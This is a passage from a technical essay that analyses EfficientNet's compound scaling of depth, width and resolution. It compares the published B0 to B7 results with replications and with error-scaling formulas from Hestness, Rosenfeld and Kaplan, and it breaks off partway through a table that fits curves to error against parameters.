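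The paper gives two values for the increase in resolution. The text and the caption of the corresponding figure both give d = 2.0, but the text gives r = 2.0 while the caption gives r = 1.3, with 36 layers and 299-pixel images. The caption is more likely to be right, because it states the image size in pixels and 299 was already a common choice. With 299-pixel images, the deeper network starts at about 3.6 times B0's FLOPs, and B0 needs a width factor of about 1.9 to match that. With r = 2.0, it would start at eight times B0's FLOPs, and the matching width factor would be 2.8.

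These sweeps are the paper's most direct evidence that scaling the dimensions unevenly contributes to the levelling-off. A shortage of training images could flatten both curves, but both sets of networks had the same images, and one set did better. The fixed dataset could still account for some of the widened network's disadvantage, though, because that network has more parameters and so more capacity to overfit. At 3.6 times B0's FLOPs, it has about 3.6 times B0's parameters, while the deeper, higher-resolution network has only twice B0's, because higher resolution adds no parameters.

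Tan and Le explain the need for balance mainly by the receptive field. Suppose a unit depends on a patch of 100×100 pixels. The patch spans 45% of the side of a 224-pixel image, but only 22% of the side of a 448-pixel version. A patch that covered a dog's whole head in the smaller image covers only an ear in the larger one. Adding layers enlarges the patch, so a higher resolution calls for more depth. They argue that it also calls for more width, because a finer image contains more small patterns and the network needs more channels to represent them.

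The argument makes sense, but it gives only the direction of the adjustment, not its size. Squeeze-and-excitation weakens the argument slightly, because it already gives every block in B0 a summary of the whole image. That summary has only one number per channel and no information about position, so it can't replace a larger receptive field.

### The compound rule

A designer who accepts that the three dimensions should grow together still needs to know by how much. Tan and Le tie all three to one number, the compound coefficient φ:

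d = α^φ, w = β^φ, r = γ^φ

with α·β²·γ² ≈ 2 and α, β, γ ≥ 1

The constants α, β and γ determine how the extra computation is split, and φ determines how much of it there is. The constraint follows from the cost of a stage. FLOPs are proportional to d·w²·r², so the enlarged network needs

α^φ · (β^φ)² · (γ^φ)² = (α·β²·γ²)^φ ≈ 2^φ

times the FLOPs of the baseline. Each increase of φ by one roughly doubles the computation. A designer with eight times the baseline's budget would set φ = 3 and read off the three factors.

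The older methods are special cases of this rule. With α = 2 and β = γ = 1, all the extra computation goes into depth. With β = √2 ≈ 1.41 and the others at 1, it all goes into width, and with γ = √2 it all goes into resolution. Intermediate values divide the computation among the three.

The rule also assumes that log d, log w and log r should stay in the same ratio as the network grows, since log d = φ·log α and likewise for the other two. The sweeps did not test this assumption. The best split of the computation might well be different at a hundred times the baseline's FLOPs than at twice, and the width sweeps covered too few combinations to settle this. The rule also leaves out the memory limit in the original problem, because it constrains only FLOPs.

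### The grid search for 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15

To find the constants, Tan and Le set φ = 1, which gives the enlarged network about twice B0's FLOPs. They then did a small grid search over values of α, β and γ that satisfied the constraint. The best combination was α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, which means 20% more layers, 10% more channels and images 15% larger on each side.

Tan and Le searched only around B0 because searching around a larger network would have taken much more computation. A network at φ = 1 needs about 0.75 billion FLOPs per image and the largest EfficientNet needs 37 billion, so training one candidate at the largest size would take about as much computation as training fifty at the small size. They acknowledge that searching around a large network could give better results. Bello and colleagues later objected to this extrapolation from small networks.

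Multiplying out the winning values gives

1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.2 × 1.21 × 1.3225 ≈ 1.92

Depth and width each raise the FLOPs by about a fifth, and resolution raises them by about a third. Dollár and colleagues point out that this is close to an equal split. An exact doubling split equally would multiply depth by 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26, and width and resolution by 2^(1/6) ≈ 1.12 each. A designer could have arrived at nearly the same rule without training any candidates. Tan and Le did not publish the grid or the accuracies of the rejected combinations, so it is hard to tell whether 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 were clearly better or many other splits did almost as well.

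The same step multiplies parameters (d·w²) by 1.45 and activations (d·w·r²) by 1.75, almost as much as FLOPs.

### Seven steps, and the networks Google released

Tan and Le kept the constants fixed and increased φ to produce seven larger networks, B1 to B7. If B7 is seven steps from B0, the rule predicts that it needs 1.92⁷ ≈ 96 times the FLOPs. The published figures are 37 billion for B7 and 0.39 billion for B0, a ratio of 95. PyTorch, another neural-network library, lists 37.75 billion for B7, which makes the ratio 97. A true doubling at each step would have given a ratio of 128, so using 1.92 instead of 2 reduces the computation by a quarter over seven steps. The predicted image side is 224 × 1.15⁷ ≈ 596 pixels, and the released network uses 600.

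Depth and width match less well. Seven steps give a depth factor of 1.2⁷ ≈ 3.58 and a width factor of 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95. In the code Google released for its TensorFlow library, B7 has a depth factor of 3.1 and a width factor of 2.0. Its depth corresponds to 6.2 steps, its width to 7.3 and its resolution to 7.0.

Part of the difference in depth disappears when the program builds the network. A stage can't have 9.3 blocks, so the code multiplies each stage's number of blocks by the depth factor and always rounds up. For B7, the seven stages of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 1 blocks become 4, 7, 7, 10, 10, 13 and 4. That makes 55 blocks, compared with 16 in B0, an actual depth factor of 3.44. (The first and last stages of the network keep their single layer at every size.)

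The smaller networks raise another problem, because B1 is not one step from B0. On the forum of fast.ai, a machine-learning teaching site, the author of an independent EfficientNet implementation, rwightman, worked backwards from the code and found that φ is about 0.5 for B1, 1 for B2 and 2 for B3, with the larger networks drifting away from the formula. Repeating the calculation for all seven gives the following comparison. The values of φ are the ones that fit best, and each cell shows the formula's value followed by the released or published one:

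| Network | φ | Depth factor | Width factor | Image side | FLOPs relative to B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.5 | 1.10 / 1.1 | 1.05 / 1.0 | 240 / 240 | 1.4 / 1.8 |
| B2 | 1 | 1.20 / 1.2 | 1.10 / 1.1 | 258 / 260 | 1.9 / 2.6 |
| B3 | 2 | 1.44 / 1.4 | 1.21 / 1.2 | 296 / 300 | 3.7 / 4.6 |
| B4 | 3.5 | 1.89 / 1.8 | 1.40 / 1.4 | 365 / 380 | 9.8 / 10.8 |
| B5 | 5 | 2.49 / 2.2 | 1.61 / 1.6 | 451 / 456 | 26.1 / 25.4 |
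| B6 | 6 | 2.99 / 2.6 | 1.77 / 1.8 | 518 / 528 | 50.1 / 48.7 |
| B7 | 7 | 3.58 / 3.1 | 1.95 / 2.0 | 596 / 600 | 96.3 / 94.9 |

B2 has the best proportions found in the grid search. B3 is one step further, and B4 lies between three and four steps. B5, B6 and B7 closely match five, six and seven steps in width and resolution, but their depth factors are 12 to 14% too low. Rounding up the number of layers makes up for most of that.

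In B1 and B2, rounding up makes the networks deeper than the formula specifies. B2's depth factor of 1.2 should give about 19 blocks, but the program builds 23, which is a large part of why B2 needs 2.6 times B0's FLOPs instead of 1.9 times. B1's factor of 1.1 also gives 23 blocks. As a result, neither the step from B0 to B1 nor the step from B1 to B2 enlarges all three dimensions. B1 is deeper than B0 and takes larger images but has the same width, while B2 is wider than B1 and takes larger images but has the same number of blocks.

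Widths are also rounded to multiples of eight channels. B2's width factor of 1.1 therefore leaves the 16- and 24-channel stages unchanged but widens the 40-channel stage to 48 channels, a 20% increase.

According to a Keras tutorial hosted on CoCalc, the settings of B0 to B7 are "hand-picked" and may be significantly off the formula, for several practical reasons. Some image sizes require padding the edges of feature maps with zeros, which wastes computation, especially in small networks, so B0 and B1 use 224 and 240 pixels. Channel counts have to be multiples of eight. Larger images can also exhaust memory when depth or width could still be increased. The first two reasons fit the table, but memory doesn't explain B7, whose images are slightly larger than the formula's.

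Google's later TensorFlow version of the code keeps the same depth and width factors for B0 to B7. The earlier file also lists a much larger network called L2, with a depth factor of 5.3, a width factor of 4.3 and 800-pixel images. Its depth and resolution correspond to about nine steps of the rule, but its width corresponds to fifteen.

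## 2019: what the EfficientNet experiments showed

To test the compound rule, Tan and Le enlarged B0 in four ways, each to about 1.8 billion FLOPs. Quadrupling the depth gave a top-1 accuracy of 79.0%, doubling the width 78.9% and doubling the resolution 79.1%. Compound scaling, with a depth factor of 1.4, a width factor of 1.2 and a resolution factor of 1.3, gave 81.1%.

They ran the same comparison on ResNet-50 and on the first two MobileNets. Here are the accuracies, with billions of FLOPs in brackets:

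| Network | Baseline | Depth × 4 | Width × 2 | Resolution × 2 | Compound | Lead of compound over best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% (0.4) | 79.0% (1.8) | 78.9% (1.8) | 79.1% (1.9) | 81.1% (1.8) | 2.0 points |
| MobileNetV1 | 70.6% (0.6) | not reported | 74.2% (2.2) | 72.7% (2.2) | 75.6% (2.3) | 1.4 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% (0.3) | 76.8% (1.2) | 76.4% (1.1) | 74.8% (1.2) | 77.4% (1.3) | 0.6 points |
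| ResNet-50 | 76.0% (4.1) | 78.1% (16.2) | 77.7% (14.7) | 77.5% (16.4) | 78.8% (16.7) | 0.7 points |

(B0 at double resolution should need about 1.6 billion FLOPs rather than 1.9 billion, so the factor of 2 is probably rounded.)

Compound scaling beat scaling depth, width or resolution alone every time, but its lead was only about a third as large on MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 as on EfficientNet-B0. When Tan and Le announced the work, they quoted gains of 1.4 points for MobileNet, which was the MobileNetV1 figure, and 0.7 for ResNet. They left out the smaller gain for MobileNetV2.

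Part of that smaller gain may come from extra computation, since the compound version of MobileNetV2 used 1.3 billion FLOPs and the deeper version used 1.2 billion. Increasing depth had raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by an average of 2.4 points per doubling of FLOPs. At that rate, another 0.1 billion FLOPs would add almost 0.3 points, nearly half the gain.

The rule may also suit B0 better, because Tan and Le found its constants by a grid search around B0. They used the same three factors for MobileNetV1 as for B0. A separate search around each network might have produced larger gains, but they don't report one.

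Random variation between training runs is a smaller worry. Tan and Le give a single accuracy for each network, but Wightman, Touvron and Jégou measured the variation in *ResNet strikes back* (2021) by training ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds, which determine the initial parameters and the order of the images, among other things. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 points for the difference between two single runs. If the networks in the table vary by a similar amount, even a lead of 0.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 0.2 points that separate B0's three single-dimension versions could well be.

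### Uneven growth or too few images?

The B0 comparison may also help explain why the gains from size level off. By the d·w² rule, the depth-only and width-only versions of B0 each have about four times its parameters, so overfitting might explain why both fell short of the compound network.

But overfitting from extra parameters can't explain the result for resolution. The high-resolution version has the same 5.3 million parameters as B0, and it scored two points lower than the compound network, which has about twice as many. At this size, scaling only one dimension seems to limit accuracy, apart from any shortage of training images.

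Tan and Le also compared class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's answer. The compound network's maps covered the relevant objects in more detail than the other networks' maps, some of which missed objects. This fits their explanation that larger images need more layers and channels, but it is weak evidence because they judged the maps by eye on a few randomly chosen images.

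In a graph of B0 enlarged by the same four methods as in the table, Tan and Le put the advantage of scaling all three dimensions together at up to 2.5 points. The table's comparisons cover only about a fourfold increase in FLOPs. Dollár and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 from B0 up to 4 billion FLOPs, about ten times the baseline. They found that dividing the extra computation equally among depth, width and resolution, much as Tan and Le's constants do, beat enlarging any one dimension or any pair.

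Dividing the increase in FLOPs equally among depth, width and resolution also gave better accuracy than scaling any one of them alone on two RegNets, networks with a simpler and more regular layout, starting from 0.5 billion FLOPs. Other proportions were about as accurate, and some gave much faster networks. There is therefore good evidence for increasing all three dimensions, at least up to ten times the baseline FLOPs. B7 uses 95 times B0's FLOPs, and neither group compared it with networks scaled to that size along a single dimension.

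### B0 to B7

The accuracies reported for the EfficientNets differ by up to one percentage point between versions of the 2019 paper. B0 has 76.3% in the ICML conference version, 77.3% in a revised preprint and 77.1% in the latest preprint. B7 has 84.4% in the first two of these and 84.3% in the latest.

Most of the early increase seems to come from AutoAugment, a set of image distortions chosen by an automatic search. According to *EfficientNets*, the README file in Tan and Le's code repository, training with ordinary ResNet preprocessing gives about the same results as those in the conference paper. AutoAugment adds 0.3 to 0.5 points. The slight drop in the latest version probably occurred because Tan and Le held back some training images.

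The B0 comparison above seems to mix these versions. Its compound network has the same factors and FLOPs as B3, and its 81.1% is B3's accuracy in the conference paper, but the baseline's 77.3% comes from the revised preprint. B0 scored 76.3% under the older recipe. If all four enlarged networks also used that recipe, the comparison between them is still fair, but each improved on B0 by about a point more than the table shows.

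In the conference figures, balanced growth also needed much less computation for similar accuracy. B1, though no wider than B0, reached 78.8% with 0.70 billion FLOPs, while the single-dimension networks needed 1.8 or 1.9 billion to reach almost the same accuracy.

The next table uses the latest version for B0 to B7, and sets each beside an earlier network of similar accuracy:

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Top-1 accuracy | Earlier network | Its parameters | Its FLOPs | Its accuracy |
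|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 5.3 million | 0.39 billion | 77.1% | ResNet-50 | 26 million | 4.1 billion | 76.0% |
| B1 | 7.8 million | 0.70 billion | 79.1% | ResNet-152 | 60 million | 11 billion | 77.8% |
| B2 | 9.2 million | 1.0 billion | 80.1% | Inception-v4 | 48 million | 13 billion | 80.0% |
| B3 | 12 million | 1.8 billion | 81.6% | ResNeXt-101 | 84 million | 32 billion | 80.9% |
| B4 | 19 million | 4.2 billion | 82.9% | PNASNet | 86 million | 23 billion | 82.9% |
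| B5 | 30 million | 9.9 billion | 83.6% | AmoebaNet-C | 155 million | 41 billion | 83.5% |
| B6 | 43 million | 19 billion | 84.0% | none listed | | | |
| B7 | 66 million | 37 billion | 84.3% | AmoebaNet with GPipe | 557 million | not reported | 84.3% |

The reduction in FLOPs is largest in the middle of the series. B3 is more accurate than ResNeXt-101 with about an eighteenth of the FLOPs, while B5 uses about a quarter as many FLOPs as AmoebaNet-C.

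Accuracy gains shrank as the models grew, even with compound scaling. From B0 to B3, FLOPs grow 4.6-fold and accuracy rises by 4.5 percentage points. From B3 to B5, FLOPs grow 5.5-fold and accuracy rises by 2.0 points, and from B5 to B7, FLOPs grow 3.7-fold and accuracy rises by 0.7 points. Each doubling of FLOPs multiplies the error by about 0.91 in the first range, 0.95 in the second and 0.98 in the third. The gains therefore shrink faster than under a pure power law, but estimating where the error might level off requires a fitted curve.

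B7's main rival was the 557-million-parameter AmoebaNet that Huang and colleagues trained with GPipe. The conference paper presented B7 as the new state of the art, with 84.4% accuracy against 84.3%, a difference of 50 images. In the latest version, their accuracies are equal. B7's real advantage is that it has 8.4 times fewer parameters.

EfficientNet is also faster. Tan and Le timed the networks on one core of an Intel Xeon processor, one image at a time. B7 took 3.1 seconds and the AmoebaNet took 19.0 seconds, so B7 was 6.1 times faster. B1 took 0.098 seconds and ResNet-152 took 0.554 seconds, a 5.7-fold speedup. ResNet-152 needs 16 times as many FLOPs as B1, so the speedup was only about a third as large as the reduction in FLOPs.

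### Transfer to other datasets

Tan and Le then took networks already trained on ImageNet and continued training them on eight smaller datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on five of the eight, with 9.6 times fewer parameters on average than the previous best networks.

In the paper's results, EfficientNets beat the best earlier models on CIFAR-100 (91.7% against 91.3%), the bird dataset Birdsnap (84.3% against 83.6%) and Flowers (98.8% against 98.5%). They matched the best earlier results on aircraft and food, and were 0.1 to 0.5 points behind on CIFAR-10, cars and pets. These results are still strong given that the EfficientNets were much smaller.

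The transfer results provide little evidence about the scaling rule, because Tan and Le did not include any network enlarged in only one dimension. The choice of datasets also matters. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined six datasets from practical applications whose images did not come from the web. On four of them, architectures newer than the 2014 VGG networks brought little or no improvement. ImageNet accuracy may predict accuracy much better on other collections of web photographs, and Tan and Le's eight datasets are mostly web photographs.

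### Architecture and training recipe

The comparisons with earlier networks don't isolate the effect of the scaling rule, because the EfficientNets also used layers chosen by an automatic search and a newer training recipe than most of those networks. The recipe included AutoAugment and stochastic depth, which kept each residual block with a probability of 0.8 at each training step. Only the comparisons that enlarge the same baseline in different ways isolate the rule's effect.

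Tan and Le also raised the dropout rate with network size, from 0.2 for B0 to 0.5 for B7, because larger networks overfit more easily. They describe the increase as linear, though MosaicML's *Source code for composer.models.efficientnetb0.efficientnets* has 0.5 for B6 as well. The B0 to B7 series therefore doesn't measure the effect of size alone, although adjusting regularisation is sensible if the goal is the best network at each size.

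The training recipe can make a large difference to accuracy. Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from the original 75.3% to 80.4% without changing its architecture, by training for 600 epochs with stronger augmentation and a different optimiser and loss function. This is slightly above EfficientNet-B2's accuracy and 4.4 points above the 76.0% that Tan and Le list for ResNet-50.

Dollár and colleagues removed much of this problem by training B0 to B5 and ResNet-50 with one recipe. They used the same augmentation and regularisation at every size, apart from a slightly different weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) for the EfficientNets. They trained each network three times and averaged the results, using schedules of 100, 200 and 400 epochs. Converted from errors to accuracies, these are their results beside Tan and Le's:

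| Network | Tan and Le, latest version | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.1% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| B1 | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| B2 | 80.1% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| B3 | 81.6% | 80.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| B4 | 82.9% | 82.0% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| B5 | 83.6% | 82.9% | 83.3% | not reported |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

The EfficientNet results replicate well. After 200 epochs of training, all six networks match or beat the results in the conference paper and are within 0.4 points of those in the latest version. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.18 points.

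The comparison with ResNet-50 changes much more. In Tan and Le's figures, B0 is 1.1 points more accurate than ResNet-50 with about a tenth of the FLOPs. When both models are trained with the same recipe, ResNet-50 is ahead by 1.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the schedule. B0 is still very accurate for the computation it uses, but its lead over ResNet-50 in the original figures came from the training recipe.

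B4 and ResNet-50 need about the same number of FLOPs, so they make a cleaner comparison. B4 leads by 6.9 points in Tan and Le's figures, but by only 3.2 to 4.0 points when both networks are trained with the shared recipe, so roughly half of the published gap was due to training. The other half comes from the searched architecture and the scaling rule together, and these results can't show how much each contributed. Even a shared recipe isn't perfectly neutral, because the best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, as Wightman and colleagues point out.

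Probably little of the accuracy gain from B0 to the larger networks depends on the rising dropout rate. From B0 to B5, accuracy rises by 6.5 points in Tan and Le's figures. Under the shared recipe, which stays the same for every network size, it rises by 6.5 points with the 100-epoch schedule and 6.0 points with the 200-epoch schedule.

There is still weak evidence that larger networks need more regularisation. Training for 400 epochs instead of 100 added 1.3 points for B0 but only 0.7 for B4, reducing the gap between them from 5.6 to 5.0 points. The 400-epoch results are 0.6 points above Tan and Le's latest figures for B0 and 0.2 points below them for B4. We would expect this if the larger network were starting to overfit, but the two recipes also differ in other ways, including the optimiser.

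Dollár and colleagues did not reproduce B6 or B7, where the gains are smallest. One epoch of B5 already took 41 minutes on eight graphics processors, so a 200-epoch run lasted almost six days. But the README lists results for B5 and B7 with a later augmentation method, RandAugment. It raised B5's accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7% and B7's from 84.3% to 84.7%, which widened the gap between them from 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. The networks and the labelled images were the same, so at least some of the flattening at the top of the series seems to have come from the earlier augmentation method.

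## September 2019 to 2021: error as a function of model size and data size

Tan and Le trained every EfficientNet on the same dataset, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the levelling-off came from a shortage of images. Measuring that requires varying the number of images as well as the network.

### Error against the number of training images

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, had already measured how error falls as a training set grows. They trained ResNets on subsets of ImageNet with 1 to 800 images per class. For each subset, they searched for the network with the lowest validation error, varying the depth from 10 to 200 layers and the width from 1/16 to 1.5 times the standard. The networks had 89,000 to 121 million parameters.

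With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than guessing, which gives an error of 99.9% when there are 1,000 classes. Above that, top-1 error fell as a power law in the number of images, with an exponent of 0.309, so doubling the images multiplied the error by 2^(−0.309) ≈ 0.81. The number of parameters in the best network grew as the number of images to the power 0.573, so doubling the images multiplied the parameters by about 1.5.

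In this experiment the network grew along with the dataset. When Hestness and colleagues fixed the network and added only data, the error levelled off. A speech-recognition network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. For two machine-translation networks of fixed size, a power law plus a constant matched the measured errors to within 0.6%. Conversely, in EfficientNet the network grows and the data stay the same.

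They also found that the errors of their language models drifted above the power law on large datasets. Increasing the batch size and learning rate usually closed a good part of the gap, so poorly chosen training settings can make error appear to plateau.

### Varying network and dataset together

Four months after the EfficientNet paper, Rosenfeld et al. (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, proposed a single formula for how error depends on model size and dataset size. They credit Tan and Le with noticing that error levels off as a network grows, but note that Tan and Le did not examine the role of dataset size. Rosenfeld et al. found that the plateau depends on the amount of training data.

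They used three text datasets and six image datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three collections showing textures, aircraft and human actions, each with 5,640 to 13,320 images. For ImageNet, they trained ResNet-50 at seven widths, from the standard down to 1/64 of it. Since parameters grow with the square of the width, this reduced the network from 25.5 million parameters to about 6,200. They combined these widths with seven subsets of the images, from the full training set down to 1/64 of it, or about 20 images per class, which made 49 combinations.

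Within each dataset, the training recipe stayed the same at every size. The ImageNet networks, for example, all trained for 90 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay. Any two results on a dataset therefore differ only in network width and the number of images. But settings that suit a full ResNet-50 may not suit a network 1/64 as wide, and the experience of Hestness and colleagues suggests that this mismatch can bend the error curve. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only constant settings.

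### Building the formula

Let m be the size of the network in parameters and n the number of training images. With n fixed, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that error follows a saturating power law in m:

E ≈ b·m^(−β) + a plateau that depends on n

With m fixed, it follows a saturating power law in n:

E ≈ a·n^(−α) + a plateau that depends on m

Both have to hold at once. If m is very large, the term b·m^(−β) vanishes and only the plateau that depends on n is left. But by the other relation, that plateau must itself fall as a power law in n. The simplest expression that satisfies both is

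S = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

For a fixed dataset, error levels off at a·n^(−α) + c as the network grows, so a larger dataset lowers the plateau. For a fixed network, error levels off at b·m^(−β) + c as the dataset grows. The constant c is the error that remains when both grow without limit.

This expression goes wrong for tiny networks and datasets. As m or n approaches zero, S grows without limit, but a classifier should do no worse than guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore added a correction. If G is the error from guessing (99.9% for ImageNet), it amounts to

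E = G · S / √(S² + η²)

When S is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and E is close to G. When S is much smaller than η, E is roughly (G/η)·S, so the error is approximately proportional to S. This correction was chosen for convenience and has no theoretical basis.

Multiplying a, b, c and η by the same number leaves E unchanged, so a is set to 1, which leaves five constants to fit for each image dataset. For ImageNet the values are α = 0.75, β = 0.61, b = 0.76, c = 3.63 and η = 18.5.

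These constants give sensible errors only if m and n are fractions of the full ResNet-50 and the full training set. Raw counts in the millions would shrink both power-law terms almost to zero. Read as fractions, they give the following top-1 errors:

| Share of ImageNet's training images | ResNet-50 at a quarter of its width | ResNet-50 | Plateau as width grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.7% | 27.9% | 24.3% |
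| 1/4 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 32.9% |
| 1/16 | 64.8% | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| 1/64 | 85.3% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

The plateau in the last column rises from 24.3% to 81.7% as the training set shrinks, although the design and the recipe stay the same. This is good evidence that the number of images sets at least part of the plateau. Unlimited width would lower the quarter-width network's error by 18.4 percentage points with all the images, but by only 3.6 with 1/64 of them.

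The last column also agrees with the earlier measurements of data alone. As the training set grows from 1/16 of the images to all of them, the error falls with an average slope of 0.28 on log-log axes, close to the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues found.

The absolute levels are less reliable. The formula puts the full ResNet-50 at 27.9% error, but Tan and Le list it at 24.0%.

### What the constant c contains

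For four of the six image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the fitted value of c is practically zero, so according to the formula the entire plateau in model size comes from the limited number of images. For ImageNet at full size, however, the plateau is S = 1 + 3.63, and the data term contributes only the 1.

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe c as an irreducible error that belongs to the dataset. For ImageNet, that would mean an error of about 19% even with unlimited width and images. But EfficientNet-B7 has an error of 15.7% with the existing images, so 19% can't be a limit of ImageNet.

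A more likely explanation is that c also reflects the limits of the networks they trained. They varied only the width of ResNet-50 and kept its depth, image size and 90-epoch training recipe fixed. Part of c may therefore be the penalty Tan and Le had measured for scaling a network's dimensions unevenly, which the formula cannot separate from other error that does not change with width or data.

Training itself may also contribute. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 that rules out label noise and insufficient network size as explanations. Rosenfeld divided the images into two sets, trained a small "teacher" network on one and used it to label the other. "Student" networks of various widths then learned from those labels. The labels contain no noise, because the teacher always gives the same answer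 to the same image. Any student at least as wide as the teacher could in principle copy it exactly, and the largest student had 64 times as many parameters as the teacher.

The error still levelled off as both the students and the dataset grew. Rosenfeld concludes that training failed to find a solution that existed, much as it did with the plain 34-layer network of 2015. This is a little surprising, since c was almost zero in the fit to CIFAR-10's ordinary labels.

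### How well the formula predicts

To test the formula, Rosenfeld and colleagues repeatedly fitted its constants to nine tenths of a dataset's results and predicted the remaining tenth. On every dataset, the average relative difference between predicted and measured error was below 1%, with a standard deviation below 5%. This is impressive for five or six constants and 42 to 49 results, but 5% of a 24% error is 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the 0.7 points between B5 and B7. The formula is therefore too imprecise to rank the largest EfficientNet models.

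Predicting the error of large networks from small ones is a harder test than fitting errors already measured. For ImageNet, "A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales" fitted the constants in its error formula using only networks with at most 1/16 of ResNet-50's parameters and at most 1/8 of the images. The largest of these networks had about 1.6 million parameters and was trained on about 150,000 images. The predictions for larger networks on larger datasets had a mean relative difference of 4.5% from the measured errors, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the mean difference was 0.5%.

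Extrapolation worked badly when the small networks did little better than guessing, as happened with the texture, aircraft and action images. Such results contain almost no information about α and β, so small experiments used to choose scaling rules still have to be large enough for the networks to do clearly better than guessing.

The formula also cannot represent an error that rises with size. On the action images, the largest networks did slightly worse than somewhat smaller ones even though their training error did not rise, which indicates overfitting.

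Most of these experiments changed only the width. On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues also varied the depth at several fixed widths, and the formula fitted about equally well. They expected it to hold for compound scaling too, and report that they verified this on the published EfficientNet results, but they give no constants or fit errors for that check. Those results also use only one dataset size, so the check could cover the dependence on model size m but not on dataset size n.

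Rosenfeld also concludes from the depth experiments that error depends on depth and width separately, not on the number of parameters as such. If so, the fitted values of b and β hold only for a particular network enlarged in a particular way, and a designer who switched from widening to compound scaling would have to fit them again.

### The largest useful model for a dataset

If the plateau depends on the data, there must be a size beyond which enlarging the network is hardly worthwhile. Rosenfeld and colleagues define it as the size at which the data term is T times as large as the model term:

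n^(−α) = T · b·m^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by m^β and dividing by n^(−α) gives m^β = T·b·n^α. Taking the 1/β-th power then gives the largest useful model:

m_max = (b·T)^(1/β) · n^(α/β)

They suggest T = 10 as an example. With the ImageNet constants and all the images (n = 1), m_max is 7.6^(1/0.61) ≈ 28 times the size of ResNet-50, or about 710 million parameters. Widening ResNet-50 that far would lower its error from 27.9% to 24.7%. Infinite width would lower it by only another half a percentage point.

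The figure of 710 million is an extrapolation, since no ImageNet network in the fit was larger than ResNet-50. It applies only to widening a ResNet-50 with that recipe. The choice of T is also arbitrary, and T = 1 would give 16 million.

The formula can also give the cheapest combination of network and dataset for a given error. With a fixed number of epochs, training computation is proportional to m·n. Minimising this product while holding S constant gives

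b·m^(−β) = (α/β) · n^(−α)

On ImageNet, the model term should therefore be about 1.2 times the data term. For the full training set, this means a network of about 12 million parameters, roughly half the size of ResNet-50. The best way to lower the error further would be to enlarge the dataset and the network together. Researchers have usually kept the dataset fixed and enlarged only the network, so each increase in size brings them closer to the plateau.

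The largest useful model grows as n^(α/β), which for ImageNet is n^1.23. A dataset half the size would therefore support a network of about 300 million parameters instead of 710 million. Hestness and colleagues had found a much smaller exponent, 0.573, for ResNets on ImageNet, but theirs describes how the size of the network with the lowest error grows. They left out weight decay, so overfitting could make a larger network worse. In the formula, a larger network is never worse, and m_max is the size beyond which the gains become small.

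### Do EfficientNets follow a power law or approach a plateau?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) read the EfficientNet results differently. In the survey of related work in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they remark that EfficientNets seem to follow an approximate power law between accuracy and model size. They had found a pure power law in networks that predict the next piece of a text. When data were plentiful, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters N, with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling N multiplied the loss by 0.95. They also found that a network's shape mattered little compared with its size.

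They give no fit for this. It also makes more sense to apply a power law to error, since accuracy can't rise above 100%.

Their own formula for limited data does have a plateau. With D for the amount of text, it is

L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^(α_D)

where N_c and D_c are constants, α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.095. When N grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the loss settles at (D_c/D)^0.095. To avoid a penalty from too little data, they calculate, an eightfold larger network needs about five times as much text. They note that Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite, with data needs growing faster than the network. The ImageNet constants of Rosenfeld and colleagues agree with the language models on this point, since a largest useful model that grows as n^1.23 means that data needs grow as m^0.81.

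A pure power law for the EfficientNets would therefore suggest that the fixed set of images had not yet become a bottleneck, even for B7. If it had, we would expect the curve to bend towards a plateau. Neither group reports a test of this, but the published results are enough for a rough one.

Gains per doubling of FLOPs already shrank faster along the series than a power law allows, and slopes on log-log axes provide the same check for parameters. Tan and Le give the validation accuracies to two decimal places in an appendix. From B0 to B4, parameters grow 3.6-fold and error falls from 22.89% to 17.11%. The slope is

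log(22.89/17.11) / log(19/5.3) ≈ 0.23

From B4 to B7, parameters grow by almost the same factor, 3.5, but error falls only to 15.74%, a slope of 0.07. If the slope had stayed at 0.23, B7's error would have been 12.9%.

Fitting curves to all eight networks leads to the same answer. With m now in millions of parameters and error in percent, the best pure power law is about 27.8·m^(−0.148). A saturating curve, 15 + 43/m, comes much closer:

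| Network | Parameters | Measured error | Power law | 15 + 43/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 5.3 million | 22.89% | 21.72% | 23.11% |
| B1 | 7.8 million | 20.87% | 20.51% | 20.51% |
| B2 | 9.2 million | 19.93% | 20.02% | 19.67% |
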